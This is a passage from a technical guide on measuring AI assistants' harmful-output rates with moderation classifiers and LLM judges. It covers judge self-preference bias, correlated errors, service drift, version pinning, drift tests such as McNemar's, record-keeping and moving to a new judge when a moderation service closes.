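Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, did this with 620 questions from doctors and eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family. Every model answered every question and ranked all eight answers without being told who wrote them. If *r<sub>k</sub>* is the rank that judge *k* gives an answer by model *j*, and there are *J* judges, the bias for that answer is

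$$D=\frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{k\neq j}r_k-r_j$$

A positive value means the model ranked its own answer closer to first than the other judges did. The value averaged 1.22 places and was positive for all eight models, from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Telling the judges who wrote each answer slightly reduced the bias, so they were probably responding to style or reasoning habits rather than a name. The doctors' review of the answers is incomplete, so the study doesn't yet show which judges were closer to expert opinion.

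The bias can extend to related models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied four open-weight model families. The difference between how each judge treated its own family and the others mostly tracked answer quality, with a correlation of 0.95. With the answering family held fixed, judges from that family gave it 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges did. Text from a judge's own family was also more predictable to it, and adjusting for this removed 61% of the effect.

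Only some judges favour models from their own family. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges did so after adjustments for quality, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no such effect in any of the three families it tested. *MHSafeEval* (2026) also found no sign of it when Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite rechecked GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on simulated counsellors, but that test is weak because it compared rates of agreement, which don't show whether one judge was more lenient.

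In *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, the odds that a judge rated an answer unacceptable were about 30% lower when the answer came from a model in the judge's own family. That would reduce a 30% chance of failing to about 23%. The comparison between models stayed much the same because the differences between them were large. A and B are much closer together, so a bias of this size could change their order.

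Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *aipsy-judge*, had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google grade one another's replies to simulated users, many in distress. On a scale from 0 to 5, Gemini rated its own replies 0.99 points higher than the other judges did. More than half of that gap is general leniency, since Gemini rated all the replies about 0.7 points higher. Claude rated all the replies about 0.6 points lower than the other judges did, but its own only 0.12 points lower. Keeman and Keeman read the 0.12 points as mild self-criticism, though Claude was less harsh on its own replies than on the replies overall. Claude may have favoured its own replies, or they may have scored so near the top of the scale that judges had little room to differ.

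#### Does this apply to moderation classifiers?

These findings apply most directly to language-model judges like Foundry's. It is less clear whether they extend to classifiers that return category scores, and none of these studies tested whether a hosted moderation endpoint favours its vendor's models.

The closest evidence is a study of guard models by Liu and colleagues, which found that the guard models' accuracy and calibration varied with the model that wrote the answers. They suggest that training on one model's answers could be a cause, and note that Llama Guard was trained on answers by Llama models. But Llama Guard and seven of the other eight guard models, including some trained on more varied answers, had their lowest F1 on answers from Llama 2. The low scores seem more likely to reflect a feature of Llama 2's answers, perhaps that few were harmful, than a bias tied to model family.

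In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), adding retrieved documents to the context changed some guard models' verdicts. Llama Guard 2 and 4 were most stable on answers from Google's Gemma 7B, while OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B was least stable on them. Stability clearly depends on which model wrote the answer, but guard models were not consistently more stable on answers from related models.

A team can test for it directly. Suppose the hosted service belongs to B's maker, and an outside judge scores the same answers.

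| Flag rate | A's answers | B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Service from B's maker | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| Outside judge | 3.6% | 3.4% |

The service flags 0.6 points fewer of A's answers than the outside judge does, and 1.0 point fewer of B's. It is therefore 0.4 points more lenient towards B than its general leniency would explain. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) uses the same calculation with a third family as a baseline, which helps when both judges are related to models under test. The calculation can't show which judge is right, and the service might make fewer false alarms on B, so the team needs human labels to interpret the 0.4-point difference.

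### Judges that learned from the same data

Two judges may agree because both are right or because both learned the same mistakes. *UniDetox* (2025) measured toxicity with Detoxify, which was trained on Jigsaw's public data, and then repeated the evaluation with Jigsaw's Perspective. Agreement between the two shows that a result doesn't depend on one piece of software, but both may wrongly flag the same harmless mention of a minority group.

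Newer judges can be related in less obvious ways. The guard model *GLiGuard* (2026) was trained on WildGuard's training data, with extra labels from GPT-4.1. Using it to confirm verdicts from WildGuard or a GPT model would therefore not be a fully independent check.

Suppose two judges each have A's error rates, *m* = 30% and *f* = 2%, and let *φ* be the correlation between their errors, separately among harmful and harmless answers. The probability that both miss a harmful answer is

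$$m^2+\varphi\,m(1-m)$$

and the same formula with *f* gives the probability that both wrongly flag a harmless one. The table applies these formulas to A's harm rate of 1.5%.

| Correlation *φ* | Harmful answers that both miss | Chance that an answer is harmful if both flag it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent errors) | 9% | 95% |
| 0.39 | 17% | 52% |
| 0.8 | 26% | 38% |

One judge's flag already means a 35% chance of harm. With a correlation of 0.8, a second flag raises that only to 38%.

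The middle row uses the average correlation from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which tested nine language models as judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in the whole test. The number of independent judges that would carry as much information as *k* correlated ones is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\varphi}}$$

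where *φ̄* is the average correlation between pairs. For nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this is about 2.2. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly found that ten judges amounted to about 3.5. Neither study tested hosted moderation services, but services with shared training data have an obvious reason to make the same errors.

The team can use labels it already has to check whether a second judge's errors are independent of the first's. People judged 197 of A's flagged answers harmless. If the second judge also has an *f* of 2% and its errors are independent, it should flag about four of them. If it flags 100, its agreement with the first judge adds little evidence that an answer is harmful.

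### Remedies and their limits

The easiest remedy is to add a second judge with a different maker, different training data and, ideally, a different method. The two judges may still make the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove shared mistakes. For example, two unrelated classifiers may both flag a careful refusal because it mentions poison. The team should therefore measure how often the judges' errors overlap instead of assuming that judges from different vendors are independent.

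Human labels on a random sample are the best check, because they can reveal harm that every classifier misses. The sample must come from the version under test, after any filtering or retraining, since both change *f* and *m*. In the filter example, though, a random sample of 1,000 delivered answers would include only about five harmful ones.

A developer can also reserve one judge for the final evaluation. The judge loses its independence once people use its results to choose between versions, even if they never train on its scores. Suppose a developer tests 20 equally harmful versions, all with a true flag rate of 2.4%, on 10,000 fresh prompts each. The lowest measured rate will be about 2.1% by chance. Repeated choices will also favour versions whose harmful answers the judge fails to flag. A public endpoint is hard to reserve because any developer can query it, so a private set of human-labelled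 prompts and answers is safer.

### Where a shared judge is useful

The classifier that runs in the filter is also the right judge when a company has adopted a vendor's content policy and wants to know whether its product applies that policy consistently. Another judge would apply a different definition and threshold.

Re-scoring delivered answers with the classifier that filtered them is a particularly good way to find faults in the software around the model. If the filter should block every answer above 0.5, but some delivered answers later score 0.9 on the same classifier, the likely causes are a part of the product that bypasses the filter, a failed request that the program treated as a pass, or a change in the classifier. Even one such answer warrants investigation. If no such answers turn up, the company can report that all delivered answers met the vendor's threshold, but it needs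 human labels to report a harm rate.

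## Detecting changes in the service and keeping results reproducible

The error rates *f* and *m* hold only for the version of the service that the team tested. Suppose the team tests A in January and again in June. A hasn't changed: 1.5% of its answers are still harmful, and the service still misses 30% of those. But in March the vendor retrained the service, and *f* fell from 2.0% to 1.5%. A's flag rates in January and June are

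$$0.015\times0.70+0.985\times0.020\approx3.0\%\qquad\qquad 0.015\times0.70+0.985\times0.015\approx2.5\%$$

If the team corrects the June figure with the January error rates, A's harm rate appears to have halved, from 1.5% to about 0.7%. The uncorrected fall of 0.5 points is also nearly as large as the 0.6-point gap between A and B, so a team that scored A before March and B afterwards could not compare them. Drift, a change over time in the verdicts a service gives to the same text, has caused errors like these in published research.

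### The same texts scored in 2020 and 2023

Pozzobon and colleagues ran the main experiment on drift in a moderation service. In February 2023, they sent Perspective the sentences in RealToxicityPrompts, which it had already scored by September 2020.

| | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts scoring above 0.5 | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Average score of a prompt | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Average score of a continuation | 0.38 | 0.28 |
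| Full sentences scoring 0.75 or more | 25,000 | 5,228 |

By these counts, the number of toxic prompts fell by 46%, although the paper gives the figure as 49%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way. The dataset's four score bands had been equal in size, but by 2023 the lowest held 49% of the sentences and the highest 5%.

Many of the largest changes look like corrections. The score for "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11, and the score for a sentence about the Indonesian football club Semen Padang fell from 0.87 to 0.01. Perspective also got better at detecting some unusual swear words, and the score for a prompt containing "bullshitters" rose from 0.10 to 0.78. Pozzobon and colleagues had no human labels, so they couldn't calculate *f* or *m* for either version. But even if every change were an improvement, the old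 and new scores still couldn't be compared.

Changes in the service can alter a benchmark's ranking, as happened with HELM. HELM is a living benchmark, so its maintainers add new models and keep the old results. Perspective had scored each model's output around the time the model joined, so the ranking mixed scores from different versions of the service. In April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old, researchers rescored the stored output of all 37 models. The fraction of output scored as toxic changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 0.107 to 0.090, which moved it from 35th place to 23rd. One of Microsoft's models dropped two places although its toxic fraction stayed at 0.096.

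Those jumps look large partly because the models' scores were so close that a difference of 0.017 covered twelve places. The least toxic models barely moved, so drift would seldom have misled someone choosing among them, but it would have misled anyone comparing two models in the lower half of the table.

Research on reducing toxicity had a similar problem. In 2022, Yang and colleagues published a detoxification method called UDDIA and compared it with rival methods using scores copied from a 2021 paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored UDDIA's published text a few months later, its expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. The rival methods' scores also fell, but by different amounts, and UDDIA compared less well with them than before. If a service becomes more lenient over time, a newly scored method has an unfair advantage over methods scored earlier.

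Rescoring only part of the data can also mislead. Papers usually report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts, and most sorted the prompts by their 2020 scores. When the researchers rescored the continuations but kept the old sorting, models looked less toxic than when the prompts were rescored too. This is probably because the old "toxic" group contained thousands of harmless prompts, such as the one about arthropods, which rarely lead a model to write anything offensive.

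The researchers found no announcement that would explain the size of these changes. Jigsaw had a mailing list for updates, but warned that it couldn't announce every new model and that scores might change without notice.

### Change in other commercial services

Perspective was not unusual. For *HAPI*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022) sent the same recordings, images and texts to commercial prediction services between 2020 and 2022. The services recognised speech, facial expressions, objects and the sentiment of reviews, among other things. None moderated text, but this is one of the few long records of how hosted classifiers behave. Performance shifted in more than 60% of the 63 combinations of service and dataset. Other services stayed the same for years, and Baidu's sentiment classifier gave each text the same label throughout.

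Overall accuracy was a poor measure of how much had changed. About 10% of the labels Amazon's service gave to film reviews changed, but its accuracy moved by only about one percentage point. Since a review could only be positive or negative, roughly 5% of the labels must have gone from wrong to right and roughly 5% from right to wrong. A moderation service's overall *f* could likewise stay the same while its false alarms shifted from one assistant's style of writing to another's.

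A service's confidence scores can also change while its labels stay the same. Between 2020 and 2021, the average confidence of Microsoft's speech service rose by about 30% on one dataset, while its accuracy fell slightly. After a change like that, a team that sets its own threshold would see its flag rate jump, even if the vendor's true-or-false flags didn't change.

Language models used as moderators also change between releases. *SLM-Mod* (2024) compared the May and August 2024 releases of GPT-4o on Reddit comments. Accuracy fell only from 67.7% to 65.8%, but recall fell from 55.7% to 44.7%, so *m* rose from about 44% to 55%. The August release missed 2,166 comments that the May release had correctly flagged.

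More recent work has tried to catch changes as they happen. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 language-model endpoints from ten providers with hourly requests for more than four months. It found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Two providers replied that they couldn't share details, and one of them, Nebius AI, added that it makes changes regularly. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, so a hosting company can evidently change how it runs a model even when the weights are public.

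### What a customer can fix in place

The obvious defence is to ask for the same version every time. What vendors call a version differs a great deal.

| Service | What the customer can specify | What that fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | No model version | Nothing |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | A dated snapshot | The model, according to OpenAI |
| Google Cloud's text moderation | Model version 1 or 2 | Which of two models replies |
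| Azure AI Content Safety | An API version | The format of requests and replies |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | A numbered version of the customer's guardrail | The customer's own settings |

A snapshot names one fixed model version, while an alias points to whichever version the vendor chooses. For *omni-moderation*, OpenAI lists both the alias `omni-moderation-latest` and the snapshot `omni-moderation-2024-09-26`, and presents snapshots as a way to keep a model's behaviour consistent. Hartmann and colleagues criticise OpenAI for offering a single alias whose underlying model may change. They don't mention the snapshot, which partly addresses their complaint. But the code samples in OpenAI's guide use the alias, so a team that copies them won't be using a fixed version.

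The only dated snapshot on the list is from 2024, so the alias and the dated name probably point to the same model for now. The team should still use the dated name. When OpenAI releases a new model, the alias can switch to it without any change in the team's code, and readers of the published results won't know which model produced them.

Google lets callers of its text moderation service choose between two model versions. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Natural Language V2 API*, version 1 is the default and returns only confidence scores, while version 2 adds severity scores for some categories. Google Cloud's *Version history* shows that one of its client libraries added the setting in July 2024. A script that doesn't specify a version gets the default, which Google could change, so the team should always specify one.

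An API version is a weaker guarantee. It keeps the customer's program working, but it is no reason to believe that the classifier stays the same. For example, Microsoft's *Migrate from Azure AI Content Safety public preview to GA* tells customers to replace version 2023-04-30-preview with 2023-10-01, and lists new names for several addresses and data fields.

AWS's *Deploy your guardrail* describes a version as a snapshot of a guardrail that the customer takes when satisfied with its configuration, and AWS's *CreateGuardrailVersion* recommends using versions to compare configurations. A version protects the team if a colleague changes the filter strength, but it may not protect against a change in Amazon's classifier.

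#### Does a snapshot stay the same?

A dated model name refers to a fixed version only if the vendor keeps its promise not to change the model. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested a dated model by asking language models whether to invest in a start-up, and how much, varying the founder's name and university but not the pitch. Facchini sent the same 5,400 requests to OpenAI's snapshot `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` each time, in September 2025, a year later, and five weeks after that.

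The extra money the model offered to graduates of elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations over the year, and was 0.38 five weeks later. A premium for founders with French names disappeared. A joint test of all nine effects Facchini measured showed a difference between the two years (*p* = 0.005).

This evidence is suggestive, not conclusive. No single effect passed the strictest statistical test. The 2025 program also didn't record which model had replied, so the earlier model can be identified only from the code that made the requests. Even if the change is real, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI changed the model or how it runs the model. And deciding on investments is very different from moderation. Still, the result is a good reason to keep testing a snapshot after pinning it.

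Pinned models can disappear. Of the four models that Facchini tested in 2025, only one was still available by the same name and route a year later. In their documentation, providers promised between zero and six months' notice of such changes. A name that looks like a fixed version may not be one. From October 2026, Google sent requests for `gemini-3.7-flash` to a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google documented the switch, but it would not have shown up in the records of a script that saved only the requested name.

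### Two reports from Azure users

A customer who notices a change often can't find out what caused it, as two posts on Microsoft's support forum illustrate. Each post is one customer's anecdote, and both concern the filter around Azure's language models, not the separate Azure AI Content Safety service.

In *Content Filter Severity Downgrade* (2026), a developer at LG Electronics reports that the filter had been blocking two Korean requests for news, one about information technology and one about Yemen, as high-severity violence. By January 2026 it was rating both as low severity and letting them through, although the company had not changed its settings. The developer asked whether Microsoft had changed the classifier and whether the new behaviour was deliberate.

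A week later a Microsoft moderator replied with filter settings that would block the two requests, and the developer confirmed that this had solved the problem. In the published reply, the moderator didn't say whether the classifier had changed, and treated the requests as sensitive prompts that the filter should block. An evaluator would more likely see a request for technology news as harmless and the lower severity as an improvement. The old behaviour could have come from a fault in the classifier, forgotten settings, or other text the program sent with the request.

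*Updates to content filtering?* (Donoher, 2025) describes a program that used GPT-4 to convert incident reports into structured data. One report, which probably mentioned injuries, triggered the self-harm filter about 60% of the time in July 2025. A few weeks later, the same prompt with the same settings passed every time. A volunteer moderator, who doesn't work for Microsoft, replied that Microsoft can adjust its classifiers without changing the API version and doesn't publish a list of such changes.

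Chance alone is an unlikely explanation if Donoher made enough attempts, but the post doesn't include the number. If the filter still blocked the prompt 60% of the time, the chance of five passes in a row would be 0.4<sup>5</sup>, or about 1%. Azure's filter also checks what the model writes, so the variation in July could have come from GPT-4's answers, and an update to GPT-4 could have ended it. Sending the same text directly to a moderation service rules out the model as a cause.

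### Variation between repeated calls

A service can give different verdicts on the same text within a minute, even if it hasn't changed. Language-model judges often choose their words partly at random. Classifiers vary less, but small numerical differences between a vendor's machines can move a score from 0.499 to 0.501, which changes the verdict if the threshold is 0.5.

Nearly all of this variation affects borderline texts. If a service flags a text with probability *q* on each call, the chance that two calls disagree is

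$$2q(1-q)$$

For a text that the service flags 99% of the time, this is 2%. For Donoher's prompt, with *q* = 0.6, it is 48%.

The closest data on a moderation service come from Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. They sent the same text from 3,121 Wikipedia pages to OpenAI's moderation endpoint every week in the summer of 2025. They conclude that the endpoint stayed constant between announced updates, but they also found that it flagged 92 pages (2.95%) on some dates and not on others. That is more than the roughly 75 pages (about 2.4%) it flagged in a typical week.

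The total number of flagged pages can stay steady even when many pages change status, because newly flagged pages offset those that lose their flags. But the researchers' timeline also includes results from OpenAI's older text-only model. If the count of 92 does too, much of it may come from a known change of model. The published totals don't separate the two models' results.

They also asked language models to repeat each page, and found that GPT-4.1 refused more pages about abortion in September 2025 than before. To check whether this was due to chance, they sent some pages 100 times each. GPT-4.1 refused "History of abortion" every time and "Skilled worker" never. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times out of 100 but had repeated it in the regular runs, so a study with one call per page would have recorded that page as accepted.

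The team can measure this variation by scoring the same texts twice on the same day. If 950 of 1,000 texts always get the same verdict and the service flags each of the other 50 half the time, two runs will differ on about 25 texts. That is the noise baseline, and the team should suspect drift only when a later run differs from an earlier one on more texts than that.

Some variation takes longer to appear, so the team should also repeat the test over several days or weeks. A single repeat can't show how much results usually differ between runs. In Facchini's results, another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took the investment test twice, five weeks apart, and its premium for elite graduates halved from 0.34 to 0.17. Facchini reads this fall as instability rather than drift, because the premium had already moved from 0.27 in the first half of the first run to 0.42 in the second half.

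### A reference set and a test for drift

A reference set is a fixed collection of texts that the team rescores at every evaluation. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend one for living benchmarks. If the set's scores have changed when the maintainers add a new model, they should rescore all the earlier models and mark or remove any they can't rescore.

Our team can build its reference set from answers that people have already labelled: A's 300 flagged answers, the 400 that scored between 0.2 and 0.5, and 300 of the rest. These 1,000 texts include all 590 of the 10,000 answers that scored between 0.2 and 0.8. A small change in the service is most likely to alter verdicts near the threshold, so the team will detect it far sooner with this set than with a random sample of the same size.

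*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) applies the same principle to language models. Its method first searches for inputs on which a model is almost equally likely to give either of two outputs, then resends only those inputs and compares the outputs. It detects subtle changes at about a thirtieth of the cost of alternatives.

The procedure for the team is then as follows.

1. Store the 1,000 texts in a file that nobody edits, and keep the file private so that a vendor can't train on it.
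2. Score the whole set again before using it. The team chose many of these texts because they had scored just above or below the threshold, and some of those scores were there by chance. Using them as the starting point could create changes that are only noise.
3. Repeat the scoring on the same day and on a few later days to get the noise baseline.
4. Score the set again at the start and end of every evaluation.
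5. Count the texts that have lost a flag and those that have gained one, and test the difference.

The last two steps matter even within one evaluation, since a run can take days. OpenAI's free tier accepts 5,000 moderation requests a day, so 20,000 answers from A and B take at least four days. The team should mix the two assistants' answers in random order so that a change in the service on the third day, for example, affects both assistants' results about equally.

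#### McNemar's test

Suppose that in June, 40 of the 1,000 texts have lost their flag and 15 have gained one. The other 945 have the same verdict as before. If the service had no tendency to become stricter or more lenient, each of the 55 changed texts would be equally likely to have moved in either direction. McNemar's test measures how far the counts are from an even split. With *b* for the texts that lost a flag and *c* for those that gained one,

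$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(40-15)^2}{40+15}=\frac{625}{55}\approx 11.4$$

For a statistic of this kind, 11.4 corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.0007. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven less than once in a thousand evaluations, so the service has almost certainly become more lenient on these texts.

The test is powerful because it compares the January and June results for each text. A team that had kept only the totals would know that the service flagged 300 texts in January and 275 in June. The usual test for two independent samples of 1,000 gives a *p*-value of about 0.22 for those totals, so the team would see no clear sign of drift.

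*The Moving Target* (2026) tracked how safety scores changed across successive releases of open chat models but did not keep the verdicts on individual items. As a result, it could only compare the changes with a simulation that treated every set of verdicts as independent, and nobody can now redo the analysis with matched pairs.

McNemar's test detects a change only when more verdicts move in one direction than in the other. If 60 texts had lost a flag and 60 had gained one, the statistic would be zero, although the service had changed 120 verdicts. So the team should also compare the total number of changes with the noise baseline. If about 25 verdicts change between same-day repeats, 120 changes are a strong sign that the vendor has changed something.

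The raw scores can reveal smaller changes, including ones that alter hardly any flags. Suppose the average score on a reference set of 1,000 texts falls by 0.01, and the changes for individual texts have a standard deviation of 0.05. The standard error of the average change is 0.05/√1000, or about 0.0016, so the fall is about six standard errors from zero.

Frequent testing makes false alarms more likely. A team that tests every month and reacts whenever *p* is below 0.05 has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year without drift. With a cut-off of 0.001, the chance is about 1%.

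#### After a change

The team filled the reference set with borderline texts, so a drop of 25 flags among its 1,000 texts, or 2.5 points, exaggerates the change in A's flag rate on ordinary answers. To measure that change, the team has to rescore all the stored answers.

Human labels make this much more useful, and because they describe the text, they remain valid even if the service changes. If 32 of the 40 texts that lost a flag were harmless, along with 10 of the 15 that gained one, the change is mostly good: the service now raises 22 fewer false alarms on the reference set but misses 3 more harmful texts.

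The team can reuse the same labels to calculate a new *f* and *m* for A, as long as it still estimates the January groups (flagged, just below the threshold, and the rest) separately. It only has to label newly flagged answers that nobody has read. It can then apply the new error rates to the new flags, and recalibrate its scores if it uses them as probabilities.

If the team can't rescore A's January answers because it kept only the total, it shouldn't compare the January rate with anything from June.

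### What to log and publish

Pozzobon and colleagues could run their experiment only because other researchers had released their models' outputs. They advise authors to publish model outputs with the scores and the date of scoring, and to assume that scores for unreleased text are out of date. Studies that use a moderation service need to record slightly more than this.

| Record | Why it matters |
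|---|---|
| Every prompt and answer, exactly as sent | Nobody can rescore a paraphrase |
| The raw score for every category, and the vendor's own flag | Other people can apply a different threshold |
| The date and time of each request | A change may fall in the middle of a run |
| The model requested and the model named in the reply | An alias or a redirect can make them differ |
| The API version, region and filter settings | These can change a verdict on their own |
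| The threshold and the date on which the team chose it | Readers can see that it came before the results |
| The chunk size and the rule for combining chunks | Both can alter the flags on long answers |
| Failed requests and retries | Missing scores otherwise look like harmless answers |
| Results on the reference set | They show whether two evaluations are comparable |

The model name is easy to save with each result because, according to OpenAI's *Moderations*, every response from the endpoint includes a `model` field. According to the same reference, the endpoint still accepts `text-moderation-latest` and `text-moderation-stable`, which are undated names for the older text-only service, so "we used OpenAI's moderation API" could refer to very different classifiers.

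Facchini's 2025 run, which did not record such names, shows how hard they are to recover later. For three of the four models, Facchini could compare token counts with old billing records, but OpenAI's usage history no longer went back that far. A file of the exact prompts did survive, and a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if a single character does) showed that it matched the 2026 file.

Stored outputs can also show that a service has not changed. To find the age of the model behind OpenAI's `text-moderation-latest`, Dai and colleagues sent it texts that an earlier study had used. The outputs matched those the study had recorded, which let them date the model to July 2024.

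Some answers are too dangerous or private to publish. Hartmann and colleagues faced a related problem with copyright and access rules when they released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. They published each text's identifier, score and query details, but not the text itself. Anyone who wants to rescore the texts therefore has to find the originals, some of which may no longer be online. A team with dangerous answers can publish hashes and scores, and show the answers to other researchers on request.

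Our team's own script needs a version number too. Hartmann and colleagues point to EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open-source program for testing language models. Each test has a version number, which contributors raise whenever they make a change that affects results, recording the date and a description of the change. If our team changes its chunk size from 2,000 characters to 1,000, that is a new version of the measurement even if the service stays the same.

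### When the judge should change

A judge needs updating because language changes. Hartmann and colleagues accept that new slurs and coded expressions made it necessary to retrain Perspective, but they object that Jigsaw did so without announcing it. The older version also gave high scores to mentions of a football club and of arthropods, so few evaluators would want it back.

A frozen judge ages in a way that a reference set can't detect. The same old texts keep getting the same old verdicts, so every test for drift comes back clean. Meanwhile, suppose that 10% of A's harmful answers come to use expressions that the model has never seen, and that it misses all of these. The overall miss rate rises from 30% to

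$$0.10+0.90\times0.30=37\%$$

The service then catches about 94 of A's 150 harmful answers instead of 105. A's flag rate falls slightly, and A looks a little safer because the judge is out of date. The team can detect this only by having people label recent answers, so it should label a fresh sample from time to time, even when results on the reference set have not changed. It should also add recent texts to the set as a separate block, so that it can still compare results on the old block with those from earlier years.

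When a better version becomes available, the team should score one complete set of answers with both versions before it stops using the old one. It can then publish both rates. If A gets 3.0% from the old version and 2.5% from the new one on the same answers, readers who later compare A's results across the switch will know that 0.5 percentage points of the fall came from the change of judge.

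## Moving to another judge when a service closes or falls short

A vendor may offer no better version at all and simply close the service. The time customers get to prepare varies widely.

### Four closures

| Service | What ends, and when | Notice | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's `text-moderation` models | Access ended on 27 October 2025 | Six months | `omni-moderation` |
| Amazon Comprehend's prompt safety classification | Sign-up by new customers ended on 30 April 2026 | Recent users keep access | Amazon Bedrock Guardrails |
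| Perspective | The service ends on 31 December 2026 | About a year | None |
| Azure Content Moderator | The service ends on 15 March 2027 | About three years | Azure AI Content Safety |

The e-mail announcing Perspective's closure, reproduced in *Add Perspective API* (qixils, 2026), promised another year of service but gave new users only about one more month to join. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access or larger quotas in February 2026. A team that wasn't already a customer can't run Perspective alongside its replacement, and a customer with a small quota needs to start early, because a million texts take almost twelve days at one request a second. Jigsaw said that demand for a standalone tool had fallen as AI improved, and that it would not offer direct help with migration.

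OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the removal of three `text-moderation` model names, including the two undated ones that still appear in OpenAI's API reference. A model may therefore no longer run even if its name is still in the documentation.

In February 2024, Microsoft announced that it would retire Azure Content Moderator. Its *Content Moderator documentation* gives the date as "by February 2027", earlier than the 15 March 2027 date given elsewhere, so a team should plan for February. After that, three of the five classifiers that *Lost in Moderation* audited in 2024 will be gone, and nobody will be able to repeat its tests of them.

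The Amazon closure is narrower. According to AWS's *Amazon Comprehend feature availability change*, accounts that had used prompt safety classification in the previous twelve months can still use it, and Comprehend's other features, including toxicity detection, remain available. A team that grades answers with the toxicity scores doesn't have to move.

Providers also retire general language models. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but previews may get only two weeks, and a safety problem can shorten any of these periods. The GPT-5 snapshot of August 2025 is due to shut down on 11 December 2026. OpenAI retired the May 2024 release of GPT-4o in October, so nobody can use its ordinary API to repeat *SLM-Mod*'s comparison of that release with the next one. OpenAI has also scheduled Evals, its platform for running evaluations,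 to close on 30 November 2026. It lists no end date for `omni-moderation`.

### A changeover while both judges still run

The team can protect its old results in four steps.

1. Archive every prompt, answer, score, flag and date. Then score the stored answers with the old service one last time, because the saved scores may come from several versions of it.
2. Score the same answers with the new judge, at a threshold chosen in advance.
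3. Have people label the answers on which the two judges disagree.
4. Recompute the earlier results with the new judge, and mark any that the team can't recompute because the answers no longer exist.

Only the first step requires the old service, so a team that already has recent scores for all its answers can do the rest after the service closes.

Suppose the new judge flags 260 of A's 10,000 answers. The table shows how its verdicts overlap with the old service's 300 flags.

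| | New judge flags | New judge doesn't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old service flags | 180 (85 harmful) | 120 (18 harmful) | 300 |
| Old service doesn't flag | 80 (31 harmful) | 9,620 (about 18 harmful) | 9,700 |
| Total | 260 | 9,740 | 10,000 |

The judges disagree on 200 answers, but the team has few left to label. People have already labelled all 300 of the old flags and the 400 answers that scored between 0.2 and 0.5. If 50 of the 80 newly flagged answers are among those 400, only 30 still need labels. In this example, all 30 turn out to be harmless.

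The new judge catches 116 harmful answers where the old service caught 103, and it raises 144 false alarms instead of 197. Its error rates on A are

$$m\approx\frac{18+18}{152}\approx 24\%\qquad\qquad f\approx\frac{144}{9{,}848}\approx 1.5\%$$

Labeling only the disagreements would have shown that the new judge was better, but not how good it was, because both judges flagged the same 95 harmless answers and missed the same 18 or so harmful ones. A team that took agreement as proof would have counted all 180 shared flags as harmful, more than twice the real number. The figure of 18 is also uncertain, since about 10 of those answers were estimated from a single harmful answer found in the random sample.

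The team has to repeat the exercise for B. Suppose the new judge, which flagged 260 of A's answers, flags 270 of B's. The old service flagged 300 for A and 240 for B, so a chart of flag rates would show B overtaking A on the day of the switch. The harm rates that the team estimated from human labels stay at 1.5% for A and 0.6% for B.

### Why a conversion table fails

Two moderation services often measure different things, so converting the old scores may not work, although it would be much less work. For instance, treating 0.7 on the old service as 0.5 on the new one assumes that both scores measure the same thing, as Celsius and Fahrenheit both measure temperature.

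Microsoft, for example, replaced Azure Content Moderator with a service that uses different categories. According to Microsoft's *Text moderation concepts*, Content Moderator scores English text from 0 to 1 in three categories: sexually explicit, sexually suggestive and offensive language. Its successor gives severity levels for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and has no category for offensive language. The scores below are invented.

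| Text | Old "offensive" score | New hate level | New violence level |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This bloody printer is a piece of crap." | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| An ethnic slur | 0.95 | 6 | 0 |
| "I know which school your son goes to." | 0.05 | 0 | 4 |
| "The printer is out of paper." | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

A conversion table has to give the first two texts the same hate level, because they have the same old score. The best it can do is an average over the texts used to build it. If *k* stands for a kind of text, *P*(*k* | *s*) for that kind's share of the texts with old score *s*, and *t̄<sub>k</sub>* for its average level on the new service, the converted value is

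$$g(s)=\sum_k P(k\mid s)\,\bar t_k$$

A score of 0.95 converts to level 3 when there are equal numbers of slurs and complaints about printers, and to level 1.2 when there are four complaints for every slur. Neither level is right for a slur or for a complaint. An assistant that swears but never uses slurs would also need a different conversion table from one that uses slurs but never swears.

OpenAI's replacement poses a milder version of the same problem. The older text-only model had no category for illicit advice, so a team can't use old scores to predict how `omni-moderation` would score a guide to shoplifting. If the team counts the overall `flagged` field, its flag rate could rise after the switch just because the new model covers more categories.

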